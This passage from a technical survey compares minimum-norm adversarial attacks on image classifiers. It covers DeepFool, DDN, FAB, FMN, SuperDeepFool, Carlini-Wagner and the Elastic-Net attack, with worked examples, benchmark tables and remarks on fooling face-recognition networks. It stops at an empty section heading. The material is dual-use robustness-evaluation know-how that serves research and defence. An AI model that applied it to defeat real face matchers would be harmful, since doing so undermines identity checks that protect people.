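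With 1,000 iterations, DDN's median perturbation was 37% smaller than DeepFool's on digits and 12% smaller on a simple CIFAR-10 network. The difference on digits is partly due to DeepFool's failures, which Rony and colleagues counted as very large perturbations. The gap was far wider on a much deeper CIFAR-10 network, at 0.42 for DeepFool and 0.14 for DDN, even though DeepFool succeeded on 99.3% of images.

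DeepFool did better on ImageNet, where its median was 0.27 and DDN's was 0.32. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to whole pixel levels at every iteration and mention no such rounding for DeepFool. When most changes are much smaller than one level, rounding makes a small perturbation harder to find.

DDN's images also have little margin. *AEGIS* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker altered the colour coefficients of 3D face avatars and tried the results on a face matcher that the attacker could not inspect. DDN's perturbations had an average L2 size of 5.7, and the matcher's verification rate was still 90%. PGD with an L2 budget of 6 did only slightly better, with a rate of 80%, so DDN's weak result was probably due mostly to the small size of the perturbations rather than its search method.

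### FAB and FMN: staying close to the original image

DeepFool starts each step from the current image, regardless of how far that image has moved from the original. Croce and Hein's "fast adaptive boundary" (FAB) attack uses both images. At each iteration, FAB finds the point on the estimated boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the point nearest to the original never exceeds 10%, because the estimate is most reliable near the current image.

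FAB differs from DeepFool in other ways too:

- It takes the limits of the pixel scale into account when it computes the nearest point. DeepFool ignores them and clips the values afterwards.
- When the image fools the network, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues.
- At the end, it searches the line between the best image and the original for a closer point that still works.
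- It can start again from random points near the original.

Croce and Hein attacked six networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10, each at five L2 budgets. On average, the networks classified 56.1% of images correctly under DeepFool, but only 36.4% under FAB with 10 restarts and 35.6% with 100. In one case, accuracy was 91 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack, so a network that DeepFool could barely fool was very easy to fool with another attack.

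FAB still relies on a linear estimate of the boundary. Croce and Hein describe it as robust to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless for finding small perturbations that would succeed. It can handle masking caused by very large scores, because multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change its steps. But on the network with obscured gradients in Cinà and colleagues' test, FAB's L2 optimality was about 1%, no better than DeepFool's, while DDN reached 83%.

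FMN, the "fast minimum-norm" attack, extends DDN's approach to other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as a loop in which one step reduces the limit ε on the perturbation's size as long as the image fools the network, and the other moves the perturbation towards misclassification within that limit. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in L1 and L∞, but only comparable results in L2.

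### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary meets it at a right angle, because otherwise sliding the end point along the boundary would bring it closer to the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested for this by computing the cosine between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, where 1 means a right angle. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a wider and deeper network. This fits Rony and colleagues' finding that DeepFool came close to DDN on a simple CIFAR-10 network and fell far behind on a deep one.

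SuperDeepFool adds one correction to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the answer changes, computes the gradient there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along that gradient. If this brings back the original answer, it runs DeepFool again from the new point.

In the two-pixel example, DeepFool ended at (3, 0), where the gradient of f is (−2, 2). Projecting the perturbation onto that direction gives (1.5, −1.5). At that point f is 1.25, so the network classifies the input correctly again. One more DeepFool step leads to (1.85, −1.55), which the network misclassifies. The L2 size has now fallen from 3 to 2.41, and another round reduces it to 2.25, close to the minimum of 2.22.

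On three CIFAR-10 networks, the correction raised the average cosine to between 0.72 and 0.92. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared the attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, one trained normally and one trained on attacked images:

| Attack | Median L2, normal | Gradient calculations | Median L2, defended | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
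| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

SuperDeepFool's median perturbation is 71% smaller than DeepFool's on the normal network and 41% smaller on the defended one. FAB and FMN find perturbations almost as small, so SuperDeepFool's main advantage over them is speed. All of these perturbations are tiny. If the input is a standard 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 of 0.09 means a typical change of 0.06 of one pixel level.

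None of these tests used faces. But many face networks are deep networks of the same general type, so the perturbations DeepFool finds on them are probably much larger than the minimum too.

### Where DeepFool stands now

Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack up to 2,000 passes through the network. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool stopped after about 160 passes with an L2 optimality of 67%, while DDN, FMN and FAB used nearly all of theirs and reached 97% to 98%. DeepFool can't use the remaining passes to improve its result because it stops at the first misclassification. It is still useful for quick estimates on many images.

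For careful measurement, researchers now combine several newer attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Scionis and colleagues left DeepFool out of the seven attacks from which they built such combinations in 2026. DDN and FMN were among the candidates for L2, but the selection procedure chose neither. It chose three others:

- PDGD and ALMA, which turn the requirement that the network make an error into a penalty and adjust its weight during the search.
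- APGDmin, a form of PGD that adjusts its budget for each image.

The L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 networks not used in the selection. APGDmin sets its first budget using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool sets the length of its first step.

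## The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and its Elastic-Net extension

Unlike DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success, often for thousands of steps, and lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary the image must go. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced it to test a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. The Elastic-Net attack (EAD) uses the same loss and adds an L1 penalty, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixel values.

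### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Gradient descent cannot work directly with the condition that the network must be wrong, because an image either meets that condition or does not. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a loss f that falls as the network comes closer to the attacker's chosen answer t. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much the error matters relative to the size of the perturbation. The loss compares class scores:

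f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ)

If person t has a score of 4 and the highest-scoring other person has 9, f is 5. With κ = 0, f stops falling at 0, when the two scores are equal, and from then on the attack only reduces the perturbation. With κ = 3, f keeps falling until t's score is 3 higher than any other. For an untargeted attack, f is the correct person's score minus the highest score among the other people, with the same minimum of −κ.

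Szegedy and colleagues used a similar method, but with cross-entropy, which depends on probabilities instead of raw scores. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. Three losses based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. Cross-entropy and the class-score loss both succeeded on every image, but cross-entropy's perturbations were 25% larger on average.

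Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to how unevenly probabilities respond to changes in the pixels. A confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original image but change quickly near the boundary. For one loss, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest successful image than at the original. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

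### Searching for c

The two-pixel example shows what c does. Its f is again 5 − 2s − t + st, now with a floor of 0, and the attack minimises s² + t² + c · f:

| c | Best point (s, t) | f at that point | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.47, 0.13) | 4.0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | (1.78, −0.55) | 1.0 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | (2.07, −0.80) | 0 | 2.22 |

When c is small, the objective is lower if the classification stays correct than if the pixels change enough to make it wrong. At c = 1.5, the best point is the nearest point on the boundary, while DeepFool stopped at a perturbation of size 3. The best point is the same for larger values of c, but gradient descent is less likely to find it because its first steps follow the loss almost alone. In this example, those steps raise the second value, although the best perturbation lowers it.

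On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations grew at these higher values. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The attack finds this c by binary search. In the version described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, c doubles until the attack succeeds, and the search then narrows the range between failed and successful values. Each new value of c requires a full optimisation.

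### Keeping the pixels valid

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing each one as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimising w instead of δ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, w can take any value and the pixel remains valid. They minimise the objective with Adam, a common optimiser that uses momentum and adapts the step size for each variable. A completely black pixel would need a w of minus infinity, so software scales the values slightly before converting them.

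They also tried two simpler ways to keep pixels in the valid range. Clipping the pixels after every step can disturb an optimiser that uses momentum, because it changes the image in a way the optimiser did not compute. Clipping them only inside the loss can leave a pixel value stuck far above 1, where small changes have no effect. On MNIST, with the class-score loss, clipping inside the loss produced perturbations 18% larger than those found with tanh, but clipping after every step produced perturbations 2% smaller. The tanh substitution therefore mattered much less than the choice of loss.

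The pixel values in the final image must also be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner round the result, and if the network then classifies the image correctly, they adjust one pixel value at a time until it misclassifies the image again. They count an attack as successful only after this step.

### How much smaller than DeepFool's

DeepFool succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, so for a fair comparison Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image and kept the smallest perturbation. The average L2 size of these perturbations was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. On ImageNet, where they sampled 100 target classes per image, the average was 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

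The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 is probably too large, since even DDN only slightly improved on DeepFool when Rony and colleagues tested both on a simple CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, and their network already misclassified about a fifth of the test images, which need no perturbation in an untargeted attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

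### Adding an L1 penalty

The L2 attack tends to spread its changes over many pixel values. Twenty changes of 0.01 have the same L1 size as one change of 0.2, but their squared L2 size is 0.002 instead of 0.04. Chen and colleagues add an L1 term, so that EAD minimises

c · f(x, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

When β = 0, the middle term disappears and the objective is the same as Carlini and Wagner's. As β grows, spreading the perturbation over many pixel values reduces the penalty less, so the attack increasingly concentrates on the few that affect the scores most. Statisticians call this combination of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net and use it to select a few useful variables from many.

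The algorithm does not differentiate the L1 term. It handles that term in a separate shrinkage step:

1. Start with two copies of the original image, x and y.
2. Compute the gradient of c · f + ‖δ‖₂² at y, and take a step of size α against it.
3. Reset every pixel value that is now within β of its original. Move every other value back towards its original by β, then clip it to between 0 and 1. The result is the new x.
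4. If the network assigns x to the target class, save x as a candidate.
5. Set y to the new x plus k/(k + 3) times the difference between the new and previous x, where k counts the iterations from 0. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 adds momentum, scaled by the factor k/(k + 3), which starts at 0, reaches 0.75 by the tenth iteration and is close to 1 after a few hundred.

Here is step 3 for three pixel values with β = 0.02, which is larger than usual to make the effect visible:

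| Original | After the gradient step | Change | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.315 | +0.015 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 1.03 | +0.05 | 1.00 |

The first value moves back by 0.02. The second has changed by less than 0.02, so it returns to its original value. The third moves back to 1.01, and clipping then lowers it to 1. The L1 size of the perturbation falls from 0.125 to 0.06.

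In the first iteration, a pixel value moves by α times its gradient. Chen and colleagues mostly use β = 0.001 and start with α = 0.01, so a gradient below 0.1 moves the value by less than β and has no effect. A value returned to its original starts from there again in the next iteration, so small pushes in the same direction do not add up. For this reason, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes EAD as a Carlini-Wagner attack made sparse by leaving out pixels with small gradients.

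### Why Chen and colleagues dropped tanh

It would have been simpler to keep the tanh substitution and Adam and add β‖δ‖₁ to the objective. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 MNIST images with randomly chosen target digits. Both methods succeeded on nearly every image, with these average sizes:

| Method | β | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| tanh | 0.01 | 22.3 | 2.03 | 0.53 |
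| EAD | 0 | 22.6 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| EAD | 0.01 | 13.6 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

With β = 0 the two methods give almost the same sizes, as expected. Raising β to 0.01 cuts EAD's L1 size by 40% but increases its L2 and L∞ sizes. The same change hardly affects the tanh results, and Chen and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with other optimisers.

They attribute it to the sharp corner of the L1 penalty at zero. The slope of |δᵢ| is 1 or −1 however small δᵢ becomes, so ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero without landing on it. Shrinkage sets small changes to exactly zero, but it cannot be combined with tanh, because the simple rule in step 3 no longer minimises the L1 penalty once the variable is w.

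This explanation is sound, but the test does not show that tanh was worse at minimizing the stated objective. For a successful image with κ = 0, the loss term is zero, so the objective is β times the L1 size, plus the squared L2 size. Going by the averages at β = 0.01, tanh reached the lower value, about 0.01 × 22.3 + 2.03² = 4.3, compared with 0.01 × 13.6 + 2.40² = 5.9 for EAD.

The likely reason is that EAD shrinks the perturbation more than the standard version of this algorithm does. The standard version, also described in *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), shrinks by the step size times the penalty, which for L1 is α times β. EAD shrinks by the whole of β. With α = 0.01, this is equivalent to an L1 penalty 100 times as heavy as the one in the formula, and heavier still as α falls during the run. If the L1 weight is 1 instead of 0.01, EAD's images do have the lower cost, at about 19 against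 26. The experiment therefore compared a heavy L1 penalty with a very light one. EAD's perturbations are small in L1, but a tanh attack with a much larger β might have come closer to them.

### Choosing the final image

A run of EAD usually produces many successful images, and Chen and colleagues use two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net rule selects the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², while the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

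On MNIST with β = 0.001, the L1 rule gives a smaller average L1 size than the elastic-net rule (14.1 against 17.4), but a larger L2 size (2.21 against 2.00) and L∞ size (0.77 against 0.59). At this β the elastic-net rule is nearly an L2 rule, since the L1 term is about 0.017 and the squared L2 term about 4. A paper that reports results for "EAD" therefore needs to give the rule as well as β. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes a widely used collection of attacks, lists both as settings.

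A larger β does not always give a smaller L1 size. On CIFAR-10, under the L1 rule, the average L1 size fell from 11.0 at β = 0.00001 to 5.2 at 0.005, then rose to 6.6 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinkage.

EAD uses the same binary search for c as the Carlini-Wagner attack. By default, both attacks try nine values of c, starting from 0.001, and run 1,000 steps for each. One image therefore needs 9,000 forward and 9,000 backward passes, over 100 times as many as DeepFool used on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 steps with Adam usually came within 5% of the best result, but they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c when they compared losses.

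### Confidence and transfer to a distilled network

Carlini and Wagner set out to test a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with its scores divided by a "temperature", such as 100, before they become probabilities. A second network of the same design learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and the defender then runs it without the division. At a temperature of 100, the second network's scores are about 100 times larger than normal, and its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds their gradients to zero.

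Attacks that use probabilities then have no usable gradient, but the gradients of the scores remain usable. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image. Its average L2 perturbation on the distilled networks was 2.2 for MNIST and 0.60 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 on the undefended networks. EAD also broke distilled networks at every temperature that Chen and colleagues tried.

Raising κ helps perturbations transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one, because a wide margin on the first network leaves room for differences between their boundaries. Chen and colleagues measured how often the distilled MNIST network chose the same randomly selected target digit:

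| κ | Carlini-Wagner | EAD, elastic-net rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% |

With κ = 0, perturbations from either attack almost never transfer. Carlini-Wagner has a slightly higher transfer rate at κ = 20 and 30, and EAD has the higher rate only at larger values. Both rates eventually fall as κ increases, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the optimiser failing to find an image that the first network misclassifies by such a wide margin.

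They credit shrinkage for EAD's advantage. But EAD also replaces Adam and tanh with a different optimiser, which may be better at reaching a large κ. The transfer test does not include a run of EAD's algorithm with β = 0, which would have separated the two explanations. EAD's lead also comes mostly from difficult targets. For the easiest target digit, both attacks reached 100% at κ = 35, while for the hardest, the best rates at any κ were 87% for EAD and 30.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

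In Carlini and Wagner's own version of the test, however, transfer to the distilled network reached 100% at κ = 40. The later experiment may have used a weaker run of their attack or a stricter definition of success, and either would exaggerate EAD's lead.

The perturbations in this test are also large. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that a higher κ improves transfer but makes the image look worse. At κ = 50, EAD's successful perturbations had an average L2 size of 5.8, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about a fifth of the full pixel scale, and some pixels went almost from black to white. This is an early result on small pictures of digits, so it provides little evidence of how well EAD transfers between face networks.

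### Newer L1 attacks

Much of the computation in both attacks comes from restarting for every value of c. Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD instead adjusts the balance between size and error during a single run, giving the error more weight whenever the current image fails to fool the network and the size more weight whenever it does fool it. It still uses shrinkage for L1, and similar steps let it minimise L2, L∞ or the number of changed pixels. Matyasko and Chau ran PDPGD for 500 iterations from each starting point, while on small images they ran EAD for nine searches of 10,000 iterations each.

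Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found that earlier versions of PGD for L1 wasted part of their budget, the allowed L1 size, because they shrank the perturbation to that size before clipping the pixels to between 0 and 1. Suppose two pixel values start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and a step proposes raising them by 0.6 and 0.5. Shrinking to the budget gives changes of 0.3 and 0.2. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.2, and two fifths of the budget goes unused. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, finds the nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits, which here is 0.1 and 0.4. It also adjusts its step size and the number of values it changes at each step.

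They compared the attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all of them trained to resist attack, at an L1 budget of 12. EAD ran its full nine searches of 1,000 steps each, while L1-APGD ran 1,000 steps in total, divided between two losses. L1-APGD still lowered every network's accuracy more than EAD did, by between 2.6 and 17.9 percentage points.

Cinà and colleagues found a similar ranking with a cap of 2,000 passes. EAD came fifth in L1 on both data sets. Its optimality was 70% on CIFAR-10, against 93.2% for PDPGD, and 90.7% on ImageNet, against 98% for L1-APGD. The cap may be unfair to EAD, whose default search needs 18,000 passes, but EAD also lost in Croce and Hein's test, which had no such limit. EAD was faster than L1-APGD on ImageNet, taking 78 seconds against 1,086. Its results also depend on the software used, as another library's version reached 53.3% optimality on CIFAR-10 and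 failed on about 15% of images.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has also fallen behind. It is not among the five best L2 attacks on either data set, and DDN ranks first on both.

### Attacks that count changed pixels

L1 is partly a substitute for L0, the number of pixels or pixel values that an attack changes. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because the count stays the same under almost every small change to the perturbation. A perturbation with a small L1 size usually changes few pixels, but not always the fewest possible. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared L1-APGD with an attack that uses a different optimiser, Frank-Wolfe, and a norm very close to L1. L1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks, so sparsity depends on the optimiser as well as the norm.

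Newer attacks therefore target the number of changed values (L0) directly. One of them, σ-zero, minimises a smooth approximation of L0 and had the best L0 score in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, at 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. EAD's penalty also treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so it does not favour changes concentrated in the same pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces ATOS, an attack that can limit the number of changed values, pixels or groups of pixels.

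*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that gradients alone are a poor guide for attacks that can change a fixed number of pixels to any value. During the search, the gradient's prediction of the effect of changing one more pixel had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the true effect on nine CIFAR-10 networks, and about zero or below on ImageNet. The paper's attack, GRS, uses the gradient to choose candidate pixel swaps and the new pixel values, but keeps a swap only if the loss improves. In 17 of 18 test settings, GRS beat the standard combination of three sparse attacks or came within one percentage point of it, using less than half of that combination's maximum computation.

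## How the choice of norm changes which attack looks smallest

Every attack described so far limits or minimises the perturbation in a particular norm, so measuring size in a single norm favours the attacks designed for that norm. This is easiest to see with a linear model, where a short calculation gives the exact smallest perturbation in each norm.

### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies four pixel values by the weights 3, −2, 1 and 0.5, adds the results to get a score, and changes its answer once the score has fallen by 1.3, the margin. An attacker can lower the score by raising the second pixel value or lowering any of the others.

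The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so changing the other values by the same amount doesn't increase the perturbation's size. If all four values move by d, the score falls by (3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5)d = 6.5d, so a fall of 1.3 requires d = 1.3/6.5 = 0.2.

Under L2, the best changes are proportional to the weights. The squared weights add up to 14.25, so each change is 1.3/14.25, or about 0.091, times the weight.

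Under L1, a given amount of change adds the same amount to the perturbation's size wherever the attacker makes it. The attacker therefore changes only the first value, where each unit of change lowers the score most, and moves it by 1.3/3 = 0.433.

| Smallest in | Changes to the four values | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| L2 | −0.274, +0.182, −0.091, −0.046 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.593 |
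| L1 | −0.433, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

All three perturbations lower the score by exactly 1.3, but each is the smallest only in the norm it was chosen to minimize. The last one is more than twice as large as the first in L∞, but only slightly more than half as large in L1.

The general rule for a linear model is

smallest ‖δ‖p = margin / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Lq is the dual norm of Lp. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. The weights here have an L1 norm of 6.5, an L2 norm of 3.77 and an L∞ norm of 3. Dividing 1.3 by these norms gives 0.2, 0.344 and 0.433.

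The rule follows from Hölder's inequality, by which a perturbation can change the score by at most ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p. If the score has to change by 1.3, ‖δ‖p must be at least 1.3/‖w‖q. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same inequality to extend DeepFool to other norms.

### Which method gives which solution

FGSM with ε = 0.2 gives the L∞ solution, as does the L∞ version of DeepFool. Standard DeepFool gives the L2 solution in one step, apart from the extra 2% it adds at the end. The Carlini-Wagner attack also approaches the L2 solution if c is large enough.

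The Elastic-Net attack (EAD) is designed to find a perturbation between the L2 and L1 solutions. In this example, minimising β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² with β = 0.5 gives changes of −0.338, +0.142, 0 and 0. This perturbation has an L1 size of 0.481 and an L2 size of 0.367, both between those of the L2 and L1 solutions. Once β reaches about 1.73, only the first value changes, which is the L1 solution.

The L1 version of the fast gradient method also gives the L2 solution, so its L1 size is 37% larger than necessary.

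The three solutions differ because the weights differ in size. If all four weights had size 1.625, moving every value by 0.2 would be the smallest perturbation in L∞ and L2, and no perturbation would be smaller in L1.

The rule also leaves out the upper and lower limits on pixel values. If the first value started at 0.3, it could fall by only 0.3, and the attacker would also have to raise the second value by 0.2. The smallest L1 size would then be 0.5 instead of 0.433. This matters most for L1 attacks, because they make large changes to a few values.

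### The same pattern on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues compared their Elastic-Net attack with others on the ImageNet network Inception v3, using 100 photographs that the network classified correctly. The goal was to make the network choose a specific wrong class, selected at random. The table gives average perturbation sizes for the successful attacks. FGM is the fast gradient method, and BIM is its iterated L∞ version.

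| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 232 | 0.705 | 0.03 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| Iterated FGM, L∞ | 100% | 864 | 2.079 | 0.01 |
| Iterated FGM, L2 | 100% | 774 | 2.358 | 0.086 |
| Iterated FGM, L1 | 77% | 526 | 1.609 | 0.054 |

Carlini-Wagner, EAD and the iterated L∞ attack all succeeded every time. EAD has the smallest perturbations in L1, Carlini-Wagner in L2 and the iterated L∞ attack in L∞. With the L1 rule, EAD's perturbations are less than a fifth the size of Carlini-Wagner's in L1, but more than twice the size in L2 and about ten times the size in L∞. On the 0 to 255 scale, the largest change to any pixel value averages about 75 levels for EAD, 8 for Carlini-Wagner and 3 for the iterated L∞ attack.

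The sizes also indicate how widely each attack spreads its changes. If a perturbation changes k values, its L1 size is at most √k times its L2 size, so k is at least (L1/L2)². The average sizes give rough minimums of 650 changed values for EAD with the L1 rule, 108,000 for Carlini-Wagner and 173,000 for the iterated L∞ attack. Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have about 268,000 values.

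A single norm can hide these differences. Chen and colleagues also tried nine wrong classes per photograph and reported sizes for the easiest one. For that class, EAD with the L1 rule and the iterated L∞ attack had almost the same average L2 size, 1.167 and 1.163. But the L∞ attack's perturbations were 23 times larger than EAD's in L1, and EAD's were nearly 50 times larger in L∞.

However, an attack designed for a norm does not always produce the smallest perturbations in that norm. With random target classes, the iterated L2 attack produced larger L2 perturbations than the iterated L∞ attack. The iterated L1 attack's perturbations were more than twice as large in L1 as those of Carlini-Wagner, which does not minimise L1. Both iterated attacks took ten steps at each budget, while Carlini-Wagner took 1,000 for each value of c, so perturbation size depends on the quality of the search as well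 as the norm.

### Why the one-step attacks failed

The one-step attacks succeeded on only 1% of the photographs in L1 and L2 and 3% in L∞, even though Chen and colleagues tried 1,000 budgets for each one. Apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel scale, changing the budget just moves the image along one straight line from the original. These attacks were targeted, so that line had to reach one particular class out of 1,000. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct class, which is why Dong and colleagues' untargeted FGSM fooled similar networks on more than half of the images.

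Success rates also depended heavily on the choice of target. When Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked for any of the nine wrong classes, the one-step rates rose to between 9% and 19%. For the hardest of the nine, all three one-step attacks failed every time.

Average sizes are comparable only when the attacks succeed on much the same images. The one-step L1 attack has an average L2 size of 0.187, compared with 0.705 for Carlini-Wagner, but it succeeded on only one of 100 photographs, presumably an unusually easy one, so its average comes from that photograph alone.

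Chen and colleagues left DeepFool out of their comparison because they tested only targeted attacks, which they consider more challenging, and they describe DeepFool as an untargeted L2 attack.

### From objects to faces

With the L1 rule, EAD's perturbations were on average 37% smaller in L1 than Carlini-Wagner's on handwritten digits, 55% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 82% smaller on ImageNet. Larger images may let the attack concentrate its changes more, but the networks and classes also differed between data sets.

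These three figures come from networks that classify digits or objects, so they are not a sound basis for estimating EAD's advantage on faces, even though a typical face crop is between a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet photograph in size.

The dual-norm rule applies to faces, at least approximately. In verification, the margin is the difference between the similarity score and the threshold, and the gradient of the similarity replaces the weights. Attacks on faces should therefore show the same trade-off between norms. The perturbation sizes depend on the face network, the crop and the threshold, so they have to be measured in experiments on faces.

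### How AttackBench compares attacks

A fairer comparison ranks the attacks separately in each norm and gives them equal computation. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to do this. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. Seven of the networks have some defence against attack. All the attacks are untargeted, so the comparison can include DeepFool.

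Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the benchmark software returns the correct classification and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The software also records the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some attack software returns the last image even when an earlier one was better.

For fixed-budget attacks, the software also searches for the smallest successful budget. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has a range, then narrows that range by binary search. It tries ten budgets in total and shortens each run to stay within the cap. Like any binary search, it can miss small budgets at which FGSM succeeds.

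The optimality scores quoted in earlier sections come from this formula:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and A is the area under the curve of remaining accuracy against budget. A* is the same area when the best attack is chosen for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which these attacks fool the network on every image.

In the earlier five-image example, attack P found perturbations of size 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and attack Q found 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. If both lists cover the images in the same order, the smallest perturbations for each image are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so ε₀ is 7. If the network starts with perfect accuracy, the area for each attack is its average perturbation size, with anything above 7 counted as 7. This gives 4 for P, 5.8 for Q and 3.8 for the best combination. P's optimality is (7 − 4)/(7 − 3.8), or 94%, and Q's is 38%.

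Yet Q is the better attack at a budget of 8. P's two poor results barely lower its score because the score excludes everything beyond ε₀. Optimality is therefore a good guide to which attack usually finds the smallest perturbations, but an attacker with a fixed budget might still prefer Q.

### The rankings in each norm

These are the average scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. The second column shows the best attacks, and the third shows the methods from earlier sections. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

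| Norm | Leading attacks | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, L1-APGD 90.9% | EAD 70%, one-step FGM 28% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | Carlini-Wagner 82%, DeepFool 40.6%, one-step FGM 37.9% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | BIM 94.6%, FGSM 62.9%, DeepFool 46.8% |

DeepFool is among the five worst attacks in both L2 and L∞. The Carlini-Wagner score is the average for its best implementation. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner attack's search for c to fit it into 2,000 passes, so the full version might do better.

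BIM, one of the oldest iterated methods, comes third in L∞. Gradient-sign steps suit that norm, but iterated gradient methods do much worse in L1. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the version of PGD in Foolbox, a library of attacks, scored 96.5% in L∞, 87.3% in L2 and 58% in L1, with nearly 2,000 passes each time. We would expect this order from the linear example if the L1 version moves values in proportion to their slopes.

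On ImageNet, the leaders are the same except in L1, where L1-APGD narrowly overtakes PDPGD. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size.

### The same attack in different software

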